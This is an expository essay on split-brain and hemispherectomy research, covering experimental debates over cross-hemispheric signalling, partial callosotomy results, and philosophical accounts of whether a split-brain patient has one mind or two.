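Response times are therefore one of the best ways to settle the matter. When LB and another patient had to name one of two numbers, they took 200–300 milliseconds longer if it appeared on the left. In the 2017 study, patients were not significantly slower to point to a location on crossed trials, which counts against slow signalling for location. Volz and colleagues reply that years of practice could have made the signals fast, since avoiding a sudden obstacle depends on them. They also point out that Pinto's team didn't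 report response times for the tasks in which patients spoke. Pinto and colleagues think the patients had little reason to practise, since ordinary head and eye movements show both hemispheres the whole scene.

Each hemisphere's partial control over the arm on its own side could also explain some results. When a patient called JW saw the word "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, he drew a bow and arrow with his left hand, so his brain might have combined the two words. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, rather than a hot dog. Apparently, each hemisphere had moved the same hand to draw its own word, and nothing had combined their meanings.

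The two camps even disagree about what the 2017 data show. Pinto and colleagues report that the patients recognised both what they saw and where it was, however they answered. Volz and colleagues say that information about location, but not identity, reached the other hemisphere, as they would expect if only simple cues were available. When patients did name things shown in the left visual field, they were choosing from a limited set of options, which is when cross-cueing works best.

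Volz and colleagues also cite cases in which patients outperformed healthy people, which signalling wouldn't explain. In 1994, Luck and colleagues asked split-brain patients to search for a target among other shapes. The patients found it about twice as fast when half the shapes were on each side of the dot as when all of them were on one side. Healthy people were no faster when the shapes were divided. The patients' two hemispheres seem to have searched their own halves at the same time. In another study, patients could remember two different sequences of patterns, one on each side, while healthy people couldn't keep track of both.

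### Comparing things on purpose

In Pinto's 2017 experiments, DDC could report what was on either side but could not compare the two. This was puzzling, because being able to report both should have let him compare them. In 2023, Pinto and colleagues tested him again to see where the comparison failed.

In the first experiment, two shapes appeared together for 0.12 seconds, and DDC said whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did well when both shapes were on one side of the dot. With one on each side he did no better than chance, yet he was highly confident on 52% of those trials, compared with 21% when both were on one side. He also said the trials with one shape on each side were easier. Healthy people find them easier too, because the shapes are closer to the centre of view.

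In the second experiment, the stimuli appeared one at a time. A square or a circle appeared on one side, and after a pause, an "X" or a question mark appeared on the same side or the other. If it was an X, he had to answer "X", and if it was a question mark, he had to say which shape had appeared.

| | Both on one side | One on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 74.2% correct | 80.8% correct |
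| Question-mark trials only | 58.7% correct | 68.7% correct |

DDC did at least as well when the two items were on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the brain has two ways of combining the halves of the visual world. In healthy people, a fast, automatic route through the splenium does this without their awareness. DDC lost that route but doesn't realise it, so he relies on it and fails. He can still use a slower, deliberate route, which may carry abstract information, such as the idea of a circle.

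The scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who noticed the question mark but had forgotten the shape would still be right half the time. There were only about 48 question-mark trials of each kind, so 68.7% is probably better than chance, but 58.7% could easily be luck. Cross-cueing could also have supplied the information needed on crossed trials, since each required only one bit, either "square or circle" or "question mark or X", and the pause gave him time to send it. Pinto and colleagues think this unlikely, because the speaking hemisphere would often have had to prompt the other for information, and a patient would notice himself doing this. They also cite an earlier patient with a partly cut callosum who couldn't match shapes even after a delay.

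Whichever route DDC used, the experiment shows that a system can have the connections it needs and still fail to use them, in his case because he was confident and so had no reason to try anything else.

### One centimetre of callosum

Bekir and colleagues tested four new patients from an epilepsy centre in Bielefeld, Germany, where surgeons had completely cut the callosum in three, NR, TJ and LJ. Fernandez explains that the surgeon had planned a complete cut for the fourth, BT, but stopped early because an artery was becoming congested. This left about 1 cm of the splenium intact.

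Before surgery, doctors confirmed that all four patients' language areas were in the left hemisphere. After surgery, the researchers used simple bedside tests. The patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter held up on one side. For touch, the experimenter tapped one of a blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient indicated the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other hand. The patient also felt an object in one hand and named it. Each cell below gives the uncrossed score followed by the crossed score.

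| Test | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | Not tested |
| Locating touch | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Naming objects | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |

TJ's results for touch are the strongest evidence of disconnection. She located the touch correctly 26 times out of 26 when she answered with the touched hand, but only 4 times out of 30 when she answered with the other hand, which is no better than guessing among four fingers. When the researchers put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, even though she had located every touch on that hand when she answered with it.

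Because the splenium mostly carries visual signals, the researchers expected BT to be able to compare what he saw on both sides and to fail the touch tests, but he passed all the tests. He correctly located a touch on one hand with the other 10 times out of 10, a score that guessing would produce about once in ten million attempts. He also copied all the cube patterns with each hand.

Bekir and colleagues summarise each patient with a disconnection score:

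disconnection score = share correct on uncrossed trials − share correct on crossed trials

For locating touch, BT scores 0, NR 0.5, LJ 0.75 and TJ 0.87. So even three complete cuts didn't produce equally severe effects.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers didn't preregister it, the tests were short, and the number of trials varied widely. They stopped some tests early because patients were getting frustrated, which is why TJ has only one crossed trial for naming objects. They count a crossed score as a failure if it isn't statistically better than chance, which is a weak standard with only five trials. For example, NR named three of five objects in his left hand, when guessing would have given him one. He also did well with both hands on the cubes, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation. These weaknesses don't undermine the contrast between TJ and BT on touch,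 which is far too large to be due to chance.

The timing of the tests is a bigger problem. The researchers first tested BT almost six years after his operation, but tested NR after six months, LJ after just over two years and TJ after nearly three. Without results from soon after BT's surgery, they can't say whether he was always fine or recovered gradually. Results from the other known patients with only the splenium intact are mixed, and some of those who had trouble were tested within months of surgery. But time alone probably isn't enough for recovery, since JW, whose callosum was completely cut, still couldn't transfer touch between his hands five years later.

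### Activity in the two hemispheres

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of patients from the same group to measure functional connectivity, the extent to which activity in two areas rises and falls together. After a complete cut, the usual links between the hemispheres were severely disrupted. Patients with a partial cut, including the one who had only 1 cm of splenium left, kept widespread links.

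Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, told Fernandez that BT's scans showed signs of "unusual routing", with networks running from the front of the brain to the back. Signals that once crossed at the front may now detour through the remaining fibres. Miller suspects the reorganisation happens in the first year after surgery, and the team has begun following patients over time to check.

Functional connectivity means that activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, which can happen without either region affecting the other. Similarly, the two robots that painted opposite sides of a street did the same things at the same times with no link between them. The brainstem that the hemispheres still share could also coordinate some of their activity. But coordination is lost after a complete cut, so the shared brainstem evidently isn't enough to preserve it. This makes the loss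 more informative than the survival of coordination after a partial cut.

Some coordination survives a complete cut. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient whose surgeons had cut the callosum and other bundles four decades earlier. A visual network and part of another network were still active on both sides, and the patient could match shapes across the midline. The study suggests that connections below the hemispheres, perhaps through the cerebellum, keep these networks coordinated. An abstract in the programme of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) reports contrary evidence. Researchers simulated a cut callosum in data from healthy brains and found that the lower connections couldn't support widespread coordination between the hemispheres. But the simulation leaves out any recovery that might occur in the decades after a real cut.

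### The dispute in 2026

The two sides met at a symposium in March 2026. The programme, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), contains only short abstracts, without the data.

Edward de Haan, who worked with Pinto, presented the Italian patients and defended much the same conclusion as the 2017 paper, but more cautiously. The paper stated that cutting the callosum "does not create" two conscious perceivers, while de Haan's abstract states that it "does not necessarily create" two conscious agents.

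Miller presented results from some of the German patients with complete cuts, who had taken a computerised version of Pinto's task while a device tracked their eyes. Miller reported no sign of a unified control system. This is the most direct challenge so far, because it removes many of the differences between the two groups' methods. The abstract doesn't say how many patients took part or how they scored, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

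Both sides could be right about their own patients. DDC, one of the Italian patients, has fewer connections left than the German patients, so extra connections don't explain his results. His surgeons removed most of the anterior commissure, one of the smaller bundles between the hemispheres, while the German patients kept theirs. But DDC has had much longer to adapt, since Discover reports that both of Pinto's patients had surgery decades before the tests. DDC may have learned to send signals through his body, or his remaining pathways may have become better at carrying them. Testing the German patients again in ten years would help show whether the results differ because of time or because of differences between the patients.

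### A threshold or a proportion

BT did as well as someone with an intact callosum. If coherence between the hemispheres rose in proportion to the connections between them, he should have done only a little better than TJ. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the brain needs some minimum of connections to reorganise and work as a whole, and that the disconnection persists without it. Another patient, JKN, also kept part of the splenium but still had some trouble, perhaps because too little of it was left.

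A threshold like this could appear even if each lost fibre did equal damage. Saying how many fingers someone is holding up, from one to five, takes only about 2.3 bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intact callosum can carry 1,000 bits in the time a patient has to answer, and that copying a detailed picture takes 200.

| Share of fibres left | Bits that get across | Counting fingers | Copying a detailed picture |
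|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 10% | 100 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 1% | 10 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 0.1% | 1 | Fails | Fails |

The capacity falls steadily down the table, but each test has a sudden cut-off at a different point. BT's tests were all easy. Faster or more detailed tests might reveal losses that a bedside examination misses, especially in whatever the front of the callosum normally does. Bekir and colleagues accept that their tests may not have measured this.

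The surviving fibres need to carry the right signals as well as have enough capacity. BT's splenium would normally have been a poor route for touch. His success suggests either that his brain rerouted touch signals through it, or that the signals that cross are more abstract, such as which finger to move.

Christof Koch claimed at the symposium that, according to integrated information theory, there is a threshold during the operation where cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. BT's results fit this claim, but they fit an ordinary narrow channel between the hemispheres equally well. No patient has yet been close enough to the supposed threshold for anyone to see what happens there.

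How much connection between the hemispheres a patient needs also depends on the situation. When TJ was blindfolded, she couldn't use one hand to show where someone had touched the other, but without the blindfold she could have seen where.

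## Whether a split-brain patient is one agent or two

In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that cutting the corpus callosum would turn one self into two, just as a worm cut in half becomes two worms. William McDougall, a British psychologist who believed in something like a soul, was so sure of the opposite that he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his callosum if he ever became incurably ill. Elizabeth Schechter describes both in her book *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018). Surgeons have since performed the operation on many people, but the results haven't settled whether it creates two selves.

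One of Sperry's experiments shows why. A dollar sign appears to the left of the dot and a question mark to the right. The patient says he saw a question mark and nothing on the left. He then closes his eyes, draws what he saw with his left hand, and produces a dollar sign. When asked what he drew, he says a question mark. Once he opens his eyes, he corrects himself and may say that he drew the dollar sign by mistake.

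Researchers broadly agree that the dollar sign reached only the right hemisphere and the question mark only the left. They disagree about whether anyone *saw* the dollar sign and, if so, whether the one who saw it was also the one who said he hadn't.

### Nagel's five answers

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered five answers and rejected them all.

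| How many minds? | Nagel's objection |
|---|---|
| One, in the left hemisphere; the right is an unconscious automaton | The left hand's answers are too intelligent. If a patient had only a right hemisphere and could do this much, we would think he was conscious |
| One, in the left hemisphere, plus stray experiences in the right that belong to no mind | What the right hemisphere does is too well organised to be a set of stray experiences |
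| Two, one of which can talk | In ordinary life, the patient behaves like one person |
| One, with contents from both hemispheres that don't fit together | We can't conceive of one mind that sees both symbols at once but can't relate them |
| One in ordinary life, two during experiments | Nothing about an experiment could create a second mind and then remove it |

Nagel concluded that there may be no correct number of minds to attribute to a split-brain patient. He thought that we count minds by assuming the degree of integration found in ordinary brains, and that these patients are too integrated to have two minds but not integrated enough to have one. He presents this as a reason to be pessimistic about reconciling our everyday idea of a person with brain science.

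Nagel's argument by elimination works only if he was right to reject every alternative, and philosophers have since defended most of the answers he rejected. But they don't always mean the same thing by "mind". Some mean an agent with its own beliefs and goals, and others mean a conscious subject. It takes further argument to get from the number of agents to the number of conscious subjects, or the reverse.

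### Two minds in one person

Schechter starts from three claims that can't all be true: a split-brain patient has two minds, a split-brain patient is one person, and each person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers reject one of the first two, but Schechter rejects the third. On her view, each patient has two hemispheric systems. Each system is the whole human being minus one hemisphere, so the two share the body and the lower brain. Each is an agent and a conscious subject, but together they make up one person.

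Schechter's main argument concerns how mental states affect each other. Normally, seeing a dollar sign leads directly to the belief that there was one. In the patient, the left hemisphere acquires that belief only when the eyes are open and the drawing is in view. Schechter compares this to learning what somebody else saw by watching them point to a picture of it. She also imagines a customer exchanging emails with a company. If each reply addresses only the latest message without connecting it to the earlier ones, the customer may suspect that several people are answering.

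Split-brain patients sometimes seem to pass messages between their hemispheres on purpose. When an experimenter showed a word to the right hemisphere and asked the patient to say it aloud, the left hand might trace the letters on the back of the right hand, where the left hemisphere could feel them. Some experimenters had to tell patients not to write. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in a review of Schechter's book, thinks the tracing is good evidence that the right hemisphere has a mind. The left hand wrote on the right hand rather than on the table, which counts against another explanation he considers, that the tracing is a compulsion like the unwanted hand movements that follow some other brain injuries.

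Schechter thinks that at least four of the well-studied patients, including JW and LB, each have two minds. She thinks a patient called NG, whose hemispheres are less independent, probably doesn't.

A drawback of Schechter's view is that it gives up a rule we rely on with everyone, that each human being has only one thinker. When a friend makes a promise, we consider how reliable she is without asking which thinker in her made it. Schechter replies that a few rare exceptions needn't change how we treat other people. She must also explain why split-brain patients seem so ordinary.

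### The objection from unified behaviour

If two agents shared one body, we might expect them to fight over it. Schechter answers this objection partly by questioning how unified the patients' behaviour is. She found only one study of their daily lives, by Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie in 1985. Six patients agreed to let an observer follow them for a few days and researchers interview their families. All six behaved oddly in ways that seemed to result from the surgery, and the researchers suggested that conflict between the hemispheres might explain some of it. But Tim Bayne's *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) cites the same study to support the claim that the operation has surprisingly little effect on everyday life. The evidence is too limited to settle how unified the patients' behaviour is.

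She also argues that the two agents would mostly agree. They have the same hunger and habits, they remember the same life before surgery, and both see the same room whenever the eyes move. Even if they disagreed, neither could finish many actions without the other's cooperation. Conjoined twins, who are plainly two agents, coordinate while sharing much less of a body.

This answers the objection well, because it means we should expect mostly unified behaviour whether there are two agents or one. But for the same reason, it gives no evidence that there are two.

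The way patients talk about themselves raises a similar problem. A patient may say "I didn't mean to do that" about something the left hand did, but doesn't say "she did it". If the speaking hemisphere is one of two thinkers, it apparently hasn't noticed the other. Schechter's explanation is that people normally tell themselves apart from others by feeling one body from the inside and moving it directly, while seeing other bodies from outside. The two hemispheric systems feel and move the same body, so neither can use this method to tell itself apart from the other. Losing some control over that body wouldn't make the difference obvious either. People with addictions quit and relapse within hours, and they think something is wrong with them rather than suspecting that someone else is acting.

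This explains why two agents would look and sound like one. Schechter also uses it to argue that the patient is one *person*. She thinks a person must be able to see herself as the object of someone else's thoughts, as we do when we feel shy, and one hemispheric system can't feel embarrassed in front of the other.

This second use of the argument is more vulnerable. One of the first patients briefly referred to herself in the third person after her operation. Roelofs asked Schechter what would happen if a patient read the philosophical literature and began trying to detect the other thinker. Schechter allows that the two systems could work out the difference in theory, but not in the immediate way that people usually do. If a patient learned to do it habitually, however, her argument would seem to imply that one person had become two without further surgery.

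Conflicts that remain when both hemispheres have the same information are better evidence to look for than unified behaviour. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton stopped conflicting once he put them together, which is why they didn't make him two agents. The hemisphere controlling the hand that traces letters has different information from the speaking hemisphere, but apparently the same goal of getting the answer right. Some patients complain of continuing trouble with the left hand, which may unbutton a shirt that the patient is buttoning, or take things off a supermarket shelf that the patient doesn't intend to buy. Both hemispheres can see the shelf, so missing information doesn't explain the conflict. A few careful records of such cases would be better evidence than many reports that patients seem normal.

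### A stream that changes sides

Bayne's switch model explains the unity differently. He accepts that either hemisphere can support consciousness, but thinks usually only one does at a time. A single stream of consciousness moves between them as the patient's attention shifts.

Bayne relies on Levy's experiments with pictures made of two different halves. The patients almost always gave one answer, and nothing in their words or faces suggested that the other hemisphere objected. If two subjects had seen two different faces, one of them should sometimes have been surprised by the answer. In another experiment he cites, six patients could count dots or report digits on either side alone, but missed many when items appeared on both sides together. Hard mental work in one hemisphere can also interfere with work in the other. These results suggest that the hemispheres share one supply of attention,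 perhaps through the brainstem.

The results of Luck's search experiment are harder to explain, since the patients' hemispheres seemed to search at the same time. Bayne could reply that one of the searches was unconscious.

Oddly, patients also rarely notice the switches. Bayne admits that he has no full explanation, but he points to a study of people with brain damage who ignored things on their left. When they imagined standing in a square in Milan, they described only the buildings on their right. When they then imagined standing at the opposite end, they described only the buildings they had just left out, and showed no concern about the inconsistency.

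Sperry's dollar sign raises a further difficulty for the switch model. On that model, the patient is conscious of the dollar sign while he draws it and of the question mark while he speaks. But he speaks only moments after drawing and has no idea what he drew, so his consciousness would have to lose access to its memories whenever it switched hemispheres. Bayne answers that consciousness is unified at a time if one overall experience includes everything the subject experiences at that time, and the switch model meets this condition. But an agent model also has to predict what the patient will do next, and for that purpose a single subject who forgets everything at each switch is very much like two subjects who take turns.

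### One agent who can't compare

Pinto and de Haan argue that a split-brain patient is one agent who perceives both sides of the visual field but can't integrate them, which is close to the view Nagel found inconceivable. Their best evidence is that two patients answered accurately about what appeared on either side, using either hand or speech.

As an alternative to the cross-cueing that Volz and colleagues propose, Schechter suggests that each hemisphere may be able to control both hands and say single words, or that the hemispheres share a movement, with one shaping the hand to point and the other aiming it. She thinks the hemispheres coordinate muscles more than decisions, and that they are two agents if each can make decisions independently. One study that Bayne cites found that disconnected hemispheres seem unable to select movements independently at the same moment. That might mean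 they share a decision-maker, or that each makes its own decisions but has to take turns using a resource they share.

Anyone who holds the one-agent view has to explain what it is like to see two shapes and be unable to tell whether they match. Two experiences have phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to have them together. They have access unity if their contents are jointly available for report and action. Pinto's patients clearly lack some access unity, but they might still have phenomenal unity.

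Bayne and the philosopher David Chalmers once suggested this, by analogy with experiments in which George Sperling briefly showed ordinary people a grid of letters. They could report only some of them, but said they had seen more. Bayne now doubts the analogy, because split-brain patients typically don't say that they saw more than they could report. DDC may be an exception, since he felt confident when comparing the two shapes. But his answers were no better than chance, so his confidence is weak evidence that he experienced the shapes together.

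### One shared feeling or two copies

Suppose an upsetting picture appears on a patient's left. The speaking hemisphere can't identify it, but the patient's mood seems to change as a whole. Michael Lockwood proposed in 1989 that consciousness in these patients is partially unified. The patient might experience the same dread together with a dollar sign and together with a question mark, without experiencing the two symbols together.

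Bayne concedes that the experimental results fit this model better than they fit two fully separate streams of consciousness. NG, for example, could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right, which requires information from both hemispheres. But she couldn't match one she felt with her right hand to one she saw on the left.

Partial unity may not make sense. *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024), by Eric Schwitzgebel, discusses a principle it calls the transitivity of unity, which says that if one subject has experiences A and B together, and B and C together, then the subject has A and C together. Lockwood's model violates this principle, and Lockwood had doubts about whether the model was coherent. Bayne objects that we can't even conceive of there being something it is like to live such a life. His objection isn't just that we can't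 imagine the life, since we can't imagine a bat's either.

Susan Hurley thought that arguments of this kind fail. A patient might have one feeling of dread that belongs with both symbols, or two identical feelings, one with each, and nothing in the experience would reveal which. She concluded that what an experience is like doesn't settle which other experiences it is unified with. Bayne draws the opposite conclusion, that one subject can't have two identical experiences at once. Hurley also drew on Justine Sergent's split-brain experiments, though the psychologist Anthony Marcel, in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?*, questioned Hurley's use of them.

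Schechter usually prefers to explain such cases by two copies of an experience rather than one shared experience. She discusses Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose heads and brains are joined. Their parents apparently learned that Tatiana dislikes ketchup when she tried to scrape it off her tongue while only Krista was eating it. Schechter thinks each girl had her own experience of the taste. Two copies and one shared experience would produce the same behaviour, so someone building an agent model can ignore the difference, but someone counting conscious subjects would need a theory of how to count experiences.

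### No definite number

In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson (2025) defend a conclusion like Nagel's without eliminating the rival answers for split-brain patients. They argue that whatever produces consciousness probably comes in degrees, so the number of subjects won't always be definite.

Some theories hold that information is conscious when it is available to many systems across the brain. Suppose there are seven such systems in two clusters. Some information reaches all seven, some reaches only one cluster, and some reaches an irregular mix of systems. There seems to be no reason to draw a sharp line between one subject with patchy access to its information and two subjects who share some of it. One objection is that nobody can imagine being an indefinite number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and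 Nelson reply that it is contradictory to ask anyone to imagine this, because they would have to imagine one definite thing it is like to be such a being, and there is no such thing.

Their argument shows that borderline cases are possible, but not that split-brain patients are among them. When the tide covers a sandbank between two hills, there may be a few minutes when it is unclear whether there is one island or two, but at high tide there are clearly two. Schechter accepts that the patients lie between one ordinary thinker and two, but thinks most of those she discusses are closer to two, because each hemisphere's states fit together well and the links between the hemispheres are limited. She also suspects that people can't stay neutral on the question. Anyone who reads that the dollar sign "reached the right hemisphere" soon starts to imagine somebody seeing it.

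### A sudden division

Integrated information theory contradicts Schwitzgebel and Nelson's answer, because its exclusion rule always produces a whole number of minds. According to Koch's 2026 abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, one mind becomes two when cutting a few more fibres lowers the integrated information score of the two hemispheres together below that of a single hemisphere. He argues that BT still has one mind and that the patients with complete cuts have two.

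*An information integration theory of consciousness*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, describes a simplified model of a brain before and after such a cut. After the cut, each hemisphere formed its own integrated system, but a much weaker system still included both hemispheres and the lower brain, so the hemispheres remained one thing in a minimal sense. Theorists added the exclusion rule, which leaves that weaker system out of the count, and the sudden change from one mind to two comes from this rule.

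We can't test the rule by observing BT's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mind divides when fewer than two million fibres are left. A patient with 2,000,100 fibres would have one mind and a patient with 1,999,900 would have two. But nearly the same signals would cross in both patients, so BT could pass all his tests with either number of fibres. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it implausible that such a small structural difference could matter so much.

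No one can calculate which side BT is on either, because there are too many ways to divide a brain's nerve cells into two groups. For *n* elements there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is about 4 × 10⁹⁰ for the 302 nerve cells of a small roundworm, and a human brain has tens of billions.

Koch could still treat good communication between the hemispheres as a rough sign that their joint score is high. But then DDC's accurate answers after a complete cut would be hard for him to explain, unless DDC's failure to compare shapes is the better sign. Researchers would have to choose between these signs before seeing the results, then test many patients with different amounts of callosum left. Even then, the results would only show how behaviour changes with the number of fibres.

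### Breakfast and a hidden comb

An observer who only wants to predict a patient's behavior can compare three models: one agent, two agents that cannot communicate, and two agents that communicate through a narrow channel.

The one-agent model is best for predicting what a split-brain patient does at breakfast. The patient wants cereal, knows where it is, and gets it. Both two-agent models predict nearly the same thing, but they require two lists of beliefs and goals, which are almost identical because both hemispheres can see the kitchen. The second list helps only occasionally, when the hands may reach for different boxes.

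Suppose the patient holds one of eight familiar objects, say a comb, in the left hand and out of sight. The patient knows what the eight objects are, but only the left hemisphere can speak. Suppose also that when a guess is wrong, the right hemisphere causes a frown, which the left hemisphere can feel.

| Model | Making breakfast | First guess at the object | Further guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Goes smoothly | Always right | None needed |
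| Two agents, no channel | Goes smoothly, with occasional clashes | Right 1 time in 8 | The patient can't tell when a guess is right |
| Two agents, narrow channel | Goes smoothly, with clashes that one side can signal to the other | Right 1 time in 8 | The patient stops at the right object, after 4.5 guesses on average |

The last model also predicts that a longer list will make the task much harder. With 500 possible objects, the patient would need about 250 guesses on average. Neither of the other models predicts this effect.

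An observer could keep the one-agent model by adding that the agent can't name things in its left hand. That exception alone would complicate the model only a little, but the observer would need another for the dollar sign and another for matching touches between the hands. The channel model explains all three with one fact about what can cross between the hemispheres. The one-agent model works well for BT on both tasks, but for TJ only at breakfast.

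An instrumentalist such as Dennett can settle for whichever model is useful for what the observer wants to predict. A realist can't, because TJ's brain has the same connections at breakfast as in the laboratory. If she has two minds when someone puts a comb in her hand, a realist will usually say that she also had two when she poured the milk. Bayne makes the same point against philosophers who say that patients have a second stream of consciousness only during experiments. Realists have to look at what happens inside the brain, but they disagree about what to count. Schechter looks for groups of states that affect one another directly, while Bayne looks for a single overall experience.

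Hurley's work suggests one way a split-brain patient could have one mind in ordinary life and two during an experiment. She thought that the processes that make up a mind could extend beyond the body. In ordinary life, TJ's moving eyes and visible hands constantly carry information between her hemispheres, and an experiment interrupts this. Godfrey-Smith thinks this possibility deserves more attention, because if a mind is a pattern of activity, it could begin or divide quickly. TJ's tests don't distinguish this view from Schechter's, since on both views she should fail when blindfolded and do much better when she can look.

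## Whether half a brain is already an agent inside a whole brain

Some people have only one working hemisphere, because surgeons removed or disconnected the other to stop severe epilepsy. Many of them talk, study and make plans like anyone else, so one hemisphere is evidently enough for an agent. An ordinary person has two, so perhaps each hemisphere, together with the body and lower brain, is already an agent or a conscious subject, and the whole person contains both.

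### Living with one hemisphere

A hemispherectomy is an operation to remove one hemisphere of the brain. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults who had the operation as children and were doing well. The table gives their scores on two parts of a standard intelligence test, on which the general population averages 100.

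| Age at surgery | Hemisphere removed | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Right | 91 | 72 |
| 4 years | Right | 109 | 95 |
| 6 years | Left | 101 | 95 |
| 7 years | Right | 105 | 74 |
| 8 years | Left | 109 | 89 |
| 11 years | Right | 118 | 86 |

Both people who lost the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, scored above 100 on the verbal test. They had strokes around the time of birth, so their right hemispheres had probably begun to take over language years before the surgery. But the operation typically causes lasting weakness on one side of the body and the lasting loss of half of the field of view.

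Kliemann and colleagues measured functional connectivity within the six patients' remaining hemispheres at rest, and compared it with that in single hemispheres from six matched volunteers and from a database of 1,482 people. The areas within each network were about as strongly connected as usual, even though most of the brain's large networks normally extend across both hemispheres. Connections between different networks were stronger than usual, and in four of the six patients they were above the 95th percentile of the database. The researchers suggest that these stronger connections may help a single hemisphere to combine information. But their preliminary results also suggest that the increase was greatest in the patients with the most cognitive difficulties, so it could instead be a sign that the brain has compensated less well.

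Six people chosen for doing well can show what one hemisphere is capable of, but not what usually happens. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) lists full IQ scores for 22 people in whom surgeons had disconnected a hemisphere. The scores range from 47 to 102, with a median of 77. A below-average IQ doesn't rule out being an agent, and brain disease, years of seizures and medication probably account for some of the shortfall.

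The effect of age at surgery is hard to separate from the effects of the disease. An adult who loses the left hemisphere usually loses most speech, while a young child can often relearn it with the right hemisphere. But Kliemann and colleagues found no evidence that earlier surgery led to more typical connections. In Bauer and colleagues' list, the average IQ is 77 for the ten people who had surgery by the age of 10 and 70 for the twelve who had it later, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Childhood surgery isn't essential for a good outcome. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected most of one hemisphere because of a stroke. His networks also had unusually strong connections with one another.

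The Wada test shows what one hemisphere can do before it has had time to adapt. A doctor injects a sedative into the artery that supplies most of the other hemisphere, which stops working normally for a few minutes. The arm opposite the sedated hemisphere goes limp. The patient tries to count, name objects and memorise pictures, which helps surgeons learn which hemisphere controls speech and whether each can support memory. Many patients stay awake and cooperate. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) cites the test, along with hemispherectomy, as evidence that one hemisphere can support consciousness. The evidence is imperfect because the drug often misses the back of the hemisphere, and some patients become unresponsive for a while. When the speaking hemisphere is sedated, doctors also have to rely on gestures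 and on what the patient remembers later.

### Hemispheres cut off inside the skull

Surgeons today usually prefer hemispherotomy, in which they cut a damaged hemisphere's connections but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The connected hemisphere supports an awake, talking person. The other one is alive, but it receives no signals from the eyes, ears or skin (some smell signals may still reach it) and can't move any part of the body.

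Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, ask whether such a hemisphere could still be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that the senses don't shape and that no movement can express. People can be conscious with very little contact with the world, as in dreams. In severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, patients can lose all movement and much of their sensation, and some who recover remember being vividly conscious. But these patients could describe what had happened once they regained contact with the world, and an isolated hemisphere will never regain it.

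Colombo and colleagues, whose team included the three philosophers and neuroscientists who had posed the question, looked for an answer in the brain's electrical activity. They used recordings from ten children, made with 19 scalp electrodes while the children were awake. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child had a recording from the year before surgery and another from 7 to 35 months after it. The researchers removed stretches with epileptic activity.

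In deep sleep, the cortex produces large, slow waves, about one per second, and relatively little fast activity. The researchers measured this balance with the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of the signal falls as its frequency rises:

power at frequency *f* ∝ *f* ^ exponent

Doubling the frequency divides the power by four if the exponent is −2 and by eight if it is −3, so slow waves dominate more with the steeper exponent. The researchers compared the patients with 44 healthy children whom another team had recorded awake and asleep.

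| | Before surgery | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex that surgeons disconnected | Most like the lightest stage of sleep | Between the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep |
| Same area in the other hemisphere | Most like wakefulness | Most like wakefulness |

The exponent fell in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. After surgery, nine had values outside the range for healthy children who were awake, and the tenth had a lower value than all but one of those healthy children. Half of each child's brain was awake, and some or all of the other half seemed to be in something like deep sleep, in some cases almost three years after surgery.

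The cause is probably the loss of signals from the thalamus and brainstem, which normally keep the cortex active, rather than the loss of the corpus callosum. The healthy hemisphere also lost its callosal connections, but its slow waves didn't increase significantly. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* supports this explanation, since it found that split-brain patients don't start sleeping with one hemisphere at a time.

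Slow waves are evidence against awareness, but they don't rule it out. Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people reported no experience in about 70% of cases from the deepest stage of non-dreaming sleep, but some experience in many of the others. People with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome have strong slow waves while they are awake and conscious. The isolated cortex also had smaller and longer waves than a sleeping one, and it had no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce in sleep. If anything, these differences make experience less likely, because small local waves without fast activity tend to go with reports of no experience.

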